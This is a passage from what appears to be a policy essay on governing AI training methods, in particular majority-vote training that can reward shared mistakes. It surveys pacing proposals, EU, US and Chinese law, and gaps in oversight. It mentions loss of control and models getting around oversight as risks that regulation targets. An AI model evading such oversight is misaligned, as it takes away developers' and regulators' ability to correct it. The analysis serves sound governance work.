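There are good reasons to base safety rules on what a model can do. A risky method does much less harm in a weak model than in a strong one. Large developers try many small changes to training, and reviewing each one would take time that safety staff need for the dangerous models. Tests of a finished model can also reveal harmful behavior even when nobody anticipated its cause.

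This last argument fails for majority-vote training on questions without known answers. Learning a shared mistake does not make a model better at building weapons or at research, so it does not bring the model closer to a threshold. A tester who knew the right answer would, if anything, score the model lower, and where nobody knows the answer, test scores will not change.

Developers could combine the two approaches by reviewing a change in method only when they apply it to one of their strongest models and it removes an outside check that earlier training had. This would exempt most experiments. It would also exempt the small trial in which researchers first develop the method, but that model's mistakes would have few consequences.

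### Slowing the research itself

In late 2026, some proposals addressed the speed of research rather than particular models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic treated the speed of research as a separate policy question from the release of dangerous models in an October 19 roadmap, and it plans a framework on research speed by January 15, 2027.

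*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some.

Anthropic also announced three steps of its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving" later models' capabilities.

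The 14-day wait limits capabilities research, which none of the thresholds does directly. But the wait starts with a new model rather than a new method. During the two weeks, researchers can keep developing training methods on their own or with older models, and Anthropic's promise doesn't require anyone to use the time to examine how the new model was trained.

Critics mainly object that the 14-day wait is too short. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites Reuters as observing that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the offer amounts to slowing down to 85. He asks readers to imagine that dangerous self-improvement takes six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would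 then add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that the United States could slow down for that long without an agreement with China, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to seek one. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

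Mowshowitz's more basic complaint, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for majority-vote training because staff could run it flawlessly and still reward a mistake that nobody recognized.

### What the law requires

GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Much of the law is therefore based on the same concern about dangerous abilities, but the European rules also cover training.

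The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize. The law largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, lists four risks that signatories must always assess. One is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model that describes its training method and how that method differs from those behind their other models.

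The code also requires signatories to report developments that could change the wider risks from AI, such as a model whose chain of thought is harder for people to read. A developer that released a very capable looped model would probably have to report this. It would not need permission to use the design, but officials could ask questions or demand further safeguards.

American law deals less with training methods. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer can meet these requirements without saying where the reward in training came from. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, takes a similar approach. Federal rules were still under debate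 in the fall of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

China directly regulates data labeling, one part of training. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt research that leads to no such service. A provider that labels data while developing its model must write clear labeling rules, train the labelers, and check a sample of the labels for accuracy. Officials were probably thinking of human labelers. The rule would cover majority-vote training only if they also counted a model's votes as labels, in which case the provider would have to check a sample of the winning answers for accuracy.

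### One method, from first trial to release

Suppose one company is subject to all these rules and uses majority-vote training for its strongest model, including on medical questions that nobody has answered. The table tracks the method from the first experiment to release.

| Step | Rule | What someone would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers try it on a small model | None | Nothing |
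| The company starts a large training run | OpenAI's monitoring | Signs of misconduct by the model |
| The run continues | OpenAI's planned safety documentation | Possibly the source of the reward, depending on the final framework |
| Staff start using the model | Anthropic's risk reports and California's law | Dangerous abilities, misalignment and attempts to get around oversight |
| Staff want its help in building the next model | Amodei's 14-day wait | Nothing |
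| The company releases it in Europe | The AI Act and the code of practice | A description of the training method |
| The company offers it to the public in China | The interim measures | A sample of winning answers, if votes count as labels |

Only the European rules clearly require a company to document how it trained the model. That is not enough to catch the risk, because a company could accurately report that it rewarded the most common answer without explaining that this also rewards common mistakes. An official would have to notice the problem and ask about it. By then the company would have finished training, and would have to retrain the model or add checks to a product it was ready to sell.

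OpenAI's planned documentation could catch the problem earlier, with little extra work, if the company asked two questions about each large run: what supplies the reward, and how often does anyone compare the reward with something outside the model? For the medical questions, the second answer would be "never", and staff could then send a sample to doctors before continuing.

Embedded evaluators could ask the same thing during a run, without relying on what a company decides to publish. No rule requires them to look for a missing outside check, so they would need the expertise to think of it and enough access to see how the company calculates the reward.
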